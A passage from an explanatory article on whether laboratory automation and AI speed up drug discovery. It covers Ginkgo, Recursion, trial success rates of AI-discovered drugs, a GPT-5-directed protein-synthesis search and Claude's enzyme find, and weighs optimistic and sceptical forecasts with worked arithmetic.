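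In July 2022, Ginkgo agreed to buy Zymergen for about $300 million, a tenth of Zymergen's value at listing. Zymergen went bankrupt the following year. A settlement of investors' claims over the share sale won initial approval in June 2026 (Price, 2026, *Zymergen Investors Get First OK For $125M Settlement*).

### Ginkgo's foundry

Ginkgo sold the engineering itself, so it didn't have to choose which products to make. Customers paid it to develop microbes in an automated "foundry", and often promised it royalties or shares as well. Because many projects would use the same robots, software and data, Ginkgo expected each experiment to get cheaper as the foundry grew. It called this Knight's Law, after its co-founder Tom Knight, and reported that each year output had roughly tripled and the cost of each operation had halved.

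If both trends continue, the foundry's total costs rise by half every year. After five years it does 243 times as much work at 7.6 times the original cost, so it needs far more paying customers to benefit from the lower unit costs.

Ginkgo's revenue from engineering cells grew from $59 million in 2020 to $144 million in 2022, and was the same in 2023. Its total revenue reached $478 million in 2022, but most of that came from Covid testing and related services. Its net loss for 2023 was nearly $900 million. Cell-engineering revenue was $174 million in 2024, including $45 million in non-cash revenue from the end of an agreement with Motif FoodWorks, a start-up Ginkgo had helped create. Without that, it would have fallen to $129 million.

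In 2020 more than two thirds of the foundry's revenue came from related companies like Motif, mostly ones in which Ginkgo held a stake. These companies may have had real uses for the work, but their spending is weaker evidence of demand than spending by independent firms.

The foundry made laboratory operations cheaper, but customers wanted a microbe that worked in their tanks and a product they could sell. Projects also had less in common than the idea of a shared foundry suggests. At Zymergen, each combination of microbe and molecule needed its own set of assays, and scientists had to update them as the strain improved.

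In 2024 Ginkgo cut about a third of its staff and began to sell its tools more widely. Its main hardware, the Reconfigurable Automation Cart, came from Zymergen. Each cart holds one laboratory instrument and connects to its neighbours by a conveyor, so engineers can assemble or rearrange a production line in hours or days. The drug company Novo, which had previously hired Ginkgo to do research, is buying a laboratory built from these carts (Chowdhry, *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*). Ginkgo also runs its own automated laboratory, Nebula, to which Araceli Biosciences (2026) has added an instrument for imaging cells.

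Selling machines is a safer business for Ginkgo because it gets paid whether or not the buyer's research succeeds. Its equipment sales are therefore evidence that laboratories want automation, but not that automation brings them products sooner.

### Recursion's pictures of cells

Recursion, founded in Utah in 2013, uses automation for phenotypic drug discovery. Its robots grow human cells in tiny wells and disturb them, for instance by switching off a gene whose loss causes a disease. They add a compound to some of the wells and stain the cells with fluorescent dyes that mark parts such as the nucleus and mitochondria. A microscope photographs each well, and a neural network converts the picture into a long list of numbers describing how the cells look.

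Software then compares the lists. If a compound makes diseased cells look healthy again, it may be worth testing as a treatment. If it makes healthy cells look as though they have lost a particular gene, it may act on that gene's protein or on a related process. Scientists can use the same pictures to look for both drugs and targets, without designing a new assay for every disease.

Recursion says it can run up to 2.2 million of these experiments a week, and it has collected about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes). Each experiment uses one well, so with 1,536 wells to a plate, that is about 205 plates a day, almost the same rate as the fastest conventional screens. The main advance was getting a detailed picture from each well instead of a single number.

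In its early years the company aimed to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases within about a decade. None of its drugs has won approval. Four of its early programmes reached mid-stage trials:

| Drug and disease | Origin of the molecule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| REC-994, for leaky blood vessels in the brain | Long-known compound | Dropped in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not last |
| REC-2282, for tumours of the nervous system | Licensed from a university | Dropped in 2025 because it looked unlikely to work |
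| REC-3964, for *C. difficile* infection | Recursion | Dropped in 2025 as the company narrowed its priorities |
| REC-4881, for inherited bowel polyps | Takeda | Phase III planned |

The drug REC-994 shows how a promising cell image can fail to predict a benefit in patients. Recursion's co-founder Chris Gibson and his colleagues had screened about 2,100 known compounds on blood-vessel cells that lacked a disease gene, and REC-994 made the cells look healthier. In a year-long trial with 62 patients, the drug met its safety goal. Brain scans showed a possible reduction in lesion size at the higher dose, but neither patients nor their doctors reported an improvement, and longer follow-up didn't confirm the reduction.

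REC-4881 has had better results in familial adenomatous polyposis, in which a faulty gene causes hundreds of bowel polyps that usually lead to cancer. In 12 patients, the typical polyp burden fell by 43% after 13 weeks. The trial had no placebo group, so a larger study has to confirm the effect. According to *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug* (Griffith, 2026), Recursion has agreed the design of a Phase III trial with the FDA and plans to start it in the second half of 2027. Recursion's AI connected the drug to the disease, but Takeda had already developed the molecule as a cancer drug.

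Recursion still has money and partners. The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026) reports that the company has enough cash to last into 2029. In August, Recursion (2026) announced that the drug company Genentech had moved the first neuroscience target from their collaboration into a joint early discovery programme. The companies signed the agreement in December 2021, so it took well over four years to reach this early stage of drug discovery.

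If a drug project takes 12 to 15 years, a company founded in 2013 should have its first drug by about 2028. Recursion isn't unusually late by that standard, but its screening capacity and existing molecules were supposed to make it much faster.

### Success rates of AI-discovered drugs

Recursion's record is too small to judge AI drug discovery as a whole. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, mostly from the consultancy BCG, published a count of AI-discovered drugs that had completed trials. The table compares their results with Norstella's industry averages for 2014 to 2023. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

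| | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Rate | Plausible range | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 47% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 28% |

The Phase I result is well above average even at the bottom of its range. If AI-discovered drugs did no better than others after Phase I, their overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 12%. But the two groups are not directly comparable, because the AI sample included repurposed drugs, which earlier developers had often already tested in people. Companies also decide whether to advance a drug after Phase I, and a young firm with few other projects has a strong reason to continue.

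Phase I mainly tests safety, so it reveals very little about whether the theory behind a drug is right. A well-made drug would pass even if it blocked a protein with no role in the disease. A high success rate in Phase I therefore suggests that AI helps chemists avoid toxic or poorly absorbed molecules. Software can learn to do this from large collections of measurements of how compounds dissolve, break down and bind to unwanted proteins. There are far fewer examples for learning which proteins matter in a disease, because each one requires a trial in patients.

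Phase II is the first real test of that choice, and ten trials are too few to judge it. If the true success rate were 40% instead of 28%, researchers would need about 115 completed trials to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Individual failures are what one would expect if AI improved molecules more than targets. In 2023 a skin cream from the British company BenevolentAI proved safe in people with eczema but did not reduce their itching or inflammation.

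### The drugs furthest along

The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill for which Takeda paid $4 billion. Its original developer, Nimbus, designed it using Schrödinger software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind, with some help from machine learning, so calling it "AI-discovered" exaggerates AI's role. In a Phase III trial, it beat deucravacitinib, an already approved pill (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to Stein Gold (2026), who led the trial, in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*.

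The results are strong evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but not that they can choose a better target. Both pills block TYK2, a protein that genetic studies had already linked to psoriasis, and the older pill had shown that blocking it works. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), a decision on approval is expected in mid-March 2027.

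AI has helped find a new use for an approved drug. In February 2020, BenevolentAI's scientists used its software to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid, and proposed the arthritis pill baricitinib. Large trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for Covid in 2022. The search identified a useful mechanism, although doctors already knew the drug calmed inflammation.

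Rentosertib is a more demanding test, because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company's software ranked possible targets and identified TNIK, a protein that scientists had mostly studied in cancer. Other software proposed molecules to block it. Insilico reported that it took about 18 months and fewer than 80 synthesized compounds to reach a drug candidate.

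The results of its Phase IIa trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking what. The main goal was to assess safety. Side effects occurred in 72 to 83% of patients on the drug and 71% of those on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment.

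The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it lasted. But a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the difference anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250, so it could be due to chance. The comparison also uses the best of three dosing schedules, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

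In July 2026, Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced a larger trial, and in September Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the first patient had received a dose. The project began around 2019 and took about seven years to reach this stage, only a year and a half of which went into finding the target and the molecule.

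## Whether AI direction changes the pattern

Insilico's software found a target and a drug candidate in about 18 months. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual time for that stage at five to six years or more. But combinatorial chemistry and screening robots also sped up early research, and the share of drugs that succeeded in trials did not rise. Supporters of AI expect a different result because AI can also decide which experiments to run. Their case combines five claims, only some of which concern predictive validity, the quality that mattered most in Scannell and Bosley's model.

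| Claim | What would improve | Effect on predictive validity |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs fewer experiments per answer | The cost of a search | None |
| AI shortens each round, so a project can go through more rounds | Speed and depth | None |
| AI draws better hypotheses from the whole literature | The share of good ideas among those tested | None |
| Learned models replace some laboratory tests | The number of candidates considered | Could rise or fall |
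| AI helps people choose or design better tests | The tests themselves | Rises |

Better hypotheses would help even if the tests stayed poor. If one candidate in 500 is good at the start instead of one in 1,000, the ratio of good to bad candidates after the same tests is about twice as high.

### Fewer experiments and faster rounds

Active learning saves experiments in well-defined searches. The median acceleration factor in published studies is six, mostly compared with random choice. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* describes a system that adjusted five conditions of an enzyme reaction and, in a small number of experiments, found good settings that agreed with earlier published results. Laboratories still rarely use such methods in routine work, according to *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free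 protein synthesis* (Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI and Ginkgo ran a much larger search, with a general AI model choosing the experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes how GPT-5 directed Ginkgo's robots in a search for a cheaper way to make protein by cell-free synthesis. In this method, biochemists break open bacteria and use the contents, called a lysate, to make protein outside a living cell. They add DNA that encodes the protein, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so a good recipe is hard to guess.

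Each round of the search had four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells. A plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each, as well as controls.
2. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots mixed the reactions, each a fiftieth of a millilitre, and usually left them for 20 hours.
4. An instrument measured how much protein each reaction had made, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

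The laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the benchmark of $698, which came from a recipe by Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*. The yield also rose by 27%, to about three grams per litre.

The result does not show that AI needs fewer experiments. Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231 mixtures in about 175 hours of laboratory work to find their recipe, using statistical design, active learning and their own expertise. GPT-5's search used about 29 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5 because Olsen and colleagues had already made the easier savings, but nobody ran a competing search from the same starting point.

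The rounds were not especially fast either, averaging a month each even though a reaction took less than a day. Between rounds, people fixed problems with ingredients that were interfering with the measurements, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improved the lysate. The last three rounds went faster, taking two months in total. Faster feedback may also have benefits that are hard to measure. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest, while those who get answers quickly tend to ask different questions.

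It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and a better lysate. For the fourth, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the benchmark recipe. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can separate the effects of these changes because they were all made at once.

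The published costs suggest that people were responsible for a good part of the saving. A litre of the reaction mixture cost $1,676 with the benchmark recipe and about $1,280 with the new one. Everything except the lysate and DNA accounted for only $143 of the old cost, so at least $250 of the fall must have come from using less lysate and DNA. The robots put the same amounts of both into every well, following a protocol Ginkgo's staff had written, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose those amounts. GPT-5 deserves more credit for the higher yield, though the better lysate probably contributed too.

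### Why protein synthesis was a favourable case

The measurement was fast and exact. The test protein was a form of green fluorescent protein, so an instrument could determine the amount by comparing its brightness with that of samples of known concentration. The cost of each recipe came from a price list. The experiments also measured their actual goal, protein per dollar, whereas a drug screen measures an effect that may or may not help a patient.

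Even so, the small wells were an imperfect guide to larger reactions. When the team remade the leading recipes in 2-millilitre tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture, the cheapest one yielded 3.04 grams per litre. It had yielded only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, the lowest of the six finalists. The finalist with the highest yield in the plates, 0.78, came fifth in the tubes. Finalists are a poor sample for judging a test, since all of them had already done well, but the example shows how easily a ranking can change with the conditions. The team could check its results by mixing a few tubes by hand, which is much easier than the clinical trial a drug company has to run.

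The recipes may not work as well for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one recipe on 12 others, and only six appeared on a standard gel, although a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the savings apply to one protein and one synthesis system so far.

GPT-5 designed 480 plates in the six rounds, and only two had fundamental flaws. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The experiment is still good evidence that AI can run a long search when the laboratory can measure the result being sought, but most of drug discovery does not meet that condition.

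### Hypotheses from literature and databases

The same experiment offers some evidence that AI can propose good ideas. Before seeing the benchmark paper, GPT-5 suggested several ingredients that were critical to the benchmark recipe's low cost, including the sugar ribose and cheaper forms of RNA's building blocks. Some older recipes already contained such ingredients, so GPT-5 may have been combining published knowledge, which is the ability claimed for AI here.

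Judging the ideas in advance was harder, and the team still had to run the experiments to find out which ones were good. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and scored each experimental design. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the two later rounds that used no scoring.

In 2026, Anthropic's new biology group tried a more open-ended search, asking Claude to look for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the Claude agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 separate sessions. One agent carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks.

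The agents started with a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They picked out about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to the scientists. One report described an unfamiliar system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a row of evenly spaced repeats, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. An agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, counted them and searched the literature before filing its report.

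*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why AI agents are useful for searching sequences. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features a programmer chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. A human expert can spot them but cannot read billions of sequences. The agents combined some of the expert's flexibility with the speed of software.

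Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last updated in late October, still describes the system's function as unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist from Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he said Anthropic's finding matched their work. According to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had steered the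 search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

If the Copenhagen work influenced the search in any way, the 21.5 hours are poor evidence of how quickly agents can find something new. If it did not, two groups reached the same result independently, which makes the result more credible but also shows that people could find it without a fleet of agents.

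In either case, the agents mined existing sequences, which decades of cheap sequencing had produced. A repeat is visible in such data as soon as somebody looks in the right place, but working out what the system does requires experiments on living cells and viruses. Biologists first noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987. They turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and the first medicine based on it won approval in 2023. Agents might have considerably shortened the gap between 1987 and 2012, since for much of that time people didn't realise what they had.

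### Learned models in place of tests

AlphaFold is the best example of a learned model that replaces laboratory work, and it depended on decades of consistent data. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a more recent case from August 2026. Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, by running existing design and folding models and screening the candidates by computer. Protein engineers have historically needed months per target, while Claude worked in sessions of up to 48 hours, with as much as 12,500 hours of processor time. None of these models predicts whether attaching to the target would help a patient.

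A model that learns only from a laboratory assay inherits the assay's faults. Suppose an assay has a predictive validity of 0.4, and software predicts the assay's results with a correlation of 0.9. If the predictions contain no other information about patients, their validity is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for the comparison of throughput and validity, the possibilities compare as follows:

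| Method | Candidates | Validity | Expected true value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assay | 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.54 |
| Software trained on the assay | 100 million | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| Better laboratory assay | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |

Software that covers 10,000 times as many candidates helps, but only slightly more than raising the assay's validity by 0.1. A model trained on patient data could avoid this limit because it might have higher validity than the assay it replaces. But patient data are scarce, and each new trial result takes years.

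Scannell told Lubroth that data, rather than algorithms, often limits computing in biology. He was fairly hopeful about some companies that start from human data, including Noetik, and about Axiom's work on predicting toxicity, though he stressed that he was judging as an outsider.

### Better tests

Using AI to choose or build better tests would directly address the main weakness, but this claim has the least evidence behind it. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that researchers can either automate their work and run far more experiments with the same 90% failure rate, or build a more precise model of the disease. His institute prefers the second approach, but he worries that tight budgets will push others to train AI on whatever data already exist.

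Scannell says some companies pick a disease model because robots can run it easily, then attach AI to it. He suspects that many of the first AI drug companies did this, and so repeated the industry's mistake of the 1990s. He says other companies start with the biology and use AI to get more out of realistic models, for instance by running them on a larger scale. He named three companies that he thinks take the biology very seriously, but he advises all three.

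AI could plausibly make it easier to check the tests companies already use. Scoring how closely animal models resemble a human disease takes an expert weeks, but much of that work is reading papers and comparing findings, which AI does quickly. Researchers also seldom get academic credit for such work, which would matter less if software did it.

Proving that a new test predicts whether drugs will help patients is much harder to speed up, because it requires results in people for many drugs, and reasoning cannot replace missing results. Companies would also still struggle to keep the benefit of a better test to themselves.

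### The case for a large acceleration

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He meant AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, directing people or robots in the laboratory and inventing new methods.

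Amodei argued that much of progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and cheap sequencing. The same scientists often make more than one of them, which he took to suggest that skill matters more than luck or resources. He also thought many could have been made earlier, since CRISPR, for example, was noticed long before anyone used it. He concluded that a large number of very capable AI systems could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

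He accepted that cells and animals take time to grow and that trials take years, but he expected better drugs to need shorter trials because large effects are easier to detect. The statistics support this, since a trial of a more effective drug needs far fewer patients. He also expected AI to develop cell and animal models that predict human results more accurately. His forecast therefore depends partly on better tests, which is consistent with Scannell's model.

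Amodei repeated the forecast in stronger terms at Davos in January 2025, when he said AI might make it possible to double the human lifespan within five to ten years. Anthropic set up its biology group in the spring of 2026 to find out whether general AI models can speed up discovery, and linked the announcement to his essay. Later that year, according to R&D World, one of its executives went further and said Claude could "run the work" of life sciences research and development.

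A similar view comes from Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning. "Most Nobel Prize–level discoveries are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited," he told Scientific American. He said most Nobel prizes in biology have rewarded people who connected separate areas of the field, and that brute force produces only slightly better drugs. Lila claims to have developed an experimental cell therapy for cancer at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort, but the only support so far is its own case study.

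The record of combinatorial chemistry and screening supports Beam's view of brute force. His claim about intelligence is harder to establish from Nobel prizes, because the prizes go to ideas that turned out to be right. For every prize-winning connection between two fields, scientists may have proposed many equally clever ones that failed in the laboratory. If so, AI would produce more good ideas and more failures, and somebody would still have to test them all. Beam and Amodei both run companies that would profit if they are right.

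### The case for a modest one

Scannell wrote in 2023 that AI would be "incrementally helpful but not revolutionary" in drug discovery. He argued that AI had made the most progress in chemistry, which seldom limits the industry, and the least in predicting what works in patients, and that the data are poor for diseases that still lack good treatments. He drew on two 2021 papers by the chemical-data scientists Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano, who made the same complaint about data and calculated that success rates in trials matter more than the speed or cost of discovery.

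Scannell also pointed out that computers have helped drug companies for decades while productivity fell. This is his weakest argument, because older software could not read the literature, plan an experiment or write a program to analyse the results. But it is fair of him to ask anyone who expects a revolution why AI would raise the industry's output when huge improvements in sequencing and crystallography did not.

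He still held this view in 2026, after AI agents had become common. He told Lubroth that many of the new tools were "incredibly useful", but he called the wilder forecasts about AI and drugs "just preposterous". He also argued that if AI makes one step of drug development much cheaper, companies will crowd into it, and the steps that remain slow will become more valuable. In his account, cancer research already has so many drug candidates aimed at so few targets that competition may have raised the failure rate, and cheap candidates from AI could spread the same problem to other diseases.

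Scannell's view allows for large gains that arrive late. He borrows an analogy from David Shaywitz, who compares AI with electricity in American factories. An early factory had one big steam engine, which drove every machine through belts and shafts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts, so productivity barely changed. Over the next 20 or 30 years, they rebuilt their factories to bring power directly to each worker, and productivity rose greatly. Scannell suspects that many companies that call themselves "AI-native" have adopted AI without a similar redesign.

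The analogy is reasonable, but it cannot settle the dispute. Any disappointing result over the next two decades would be consistent with it, and nobody yet knows what the equivalent of the rebuilt factory would be in drug research. An optimist could also reply that AI, unlike an electric motor, might help with the redesign. But regulators, hospitals and patients would have to agree to much of it.

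Amodei and Scannell make different forecasts, but both think that better models of disease would make a large difference. Amodei expects AI to produce them soon, while Scannell thinks that the data for them will take years to collect and that companies have too little reason to pay for it.

### Estimates of the speed-up

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI could speed up biomedical research. They divided the research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or above tenfold. They estimated that 2025 AI systems could make research about twice as fast. For the most advanced future systems, they assumed speed-ups of 25 times for physical work and 100 times for cognitive work, such as analysing data and writing papers.

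Their formula separates the work that AI can speed up from the time that biology fixes:

Total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

They applied it to a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory, including three waiting for cells or animals to grow.

| | Cognitive work | Laboratory work | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
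| Without AI | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | |
| AI systems of 2025 | 12 months | 7.5 months | 19.5 months | 1.8 times |
| Most advanced future systems | 0.2 months | 3.4 months | 3.6 months | 10 times |

In the last row, waiting takes up three of the 3.6 months. If the whole year of laboratory work were waiting, as in a study that follows patients for 12 months, even the most advanced AI could only make the project about three times as fast.

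The high estimates come from individual tasks under good conditions. One system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, which would take a person 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that the mobile robot in Liverpool worked about 40 times as fast as a person, who would need half a day for each experiment. Like the gains from screening robots, this is a gain in throughput, and it does not necessarily mean that discoveries arrive 40 times as fast. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that much of the speed of robotic systems comes from parallel work and continuous operation.

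They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the highest estimates with projects they had led. Seven of the eight thought the estimates were too high for generating hypotheses and for running experiments, as did all seven who answered the question about designing experiments. The researchers found large speed-ups more believable for ethics approvals and manuscripts. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

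Eight people is a very small sample, and they answered before the much stronger systems of 2026. Their doubts about hypotheses and experimental design may already be out of date, but the time needed to collect blood samples has not changed. The study also left out the possibility that simulations could replace experiments, so its estimates could be too low. But it measures only how quickly a project finishes, not whether the result is right or useful.

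### Speed compared with success

That omission matters for medicine. Suppose a drug project takes four years of discovery and then eight of development and trials, and one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, each project takes 3.6 years less. If AI instead doubles the success rate to 20%, each project still takes 12 years, but the company needs an average of five trial programmes per approved drug instead of ten.

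Now suppose the company can afford to start ten trial programmes a year:

| | Without AI | Discovery ten times as fast | Trial success doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from start to approval | 12 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Trial programmes per approval | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Approvals per year once drugs arrive | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Approvals in the first 20 years | 8 | About 12 | 16 |

Faster discovery brings every drug forward by 3.6 years, which could save many lives, and it produces more approvals than doubling the success rate for the first 15 years or so. After that, doubling the success rate produces more approvals, by a growing margin. The company with faster discovery could also start more trials, but it would have to pay for them. Trials account for about two thirds of development costs, so halving the number needed per drug would cut total costs by about a third, far more than making laboratory research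 free would.

A company could get both benefits by spending the time it saves on more rounds of testing in a realistic disease model, and so send better candidates into trials. Doubling the success rate might take only a small rise in validity, since that can be enough to double the share of good candidates. So far, though, the direct evidence on whether AI-discovered drugs work more often in patients comes from only ten completed Phase II trials.
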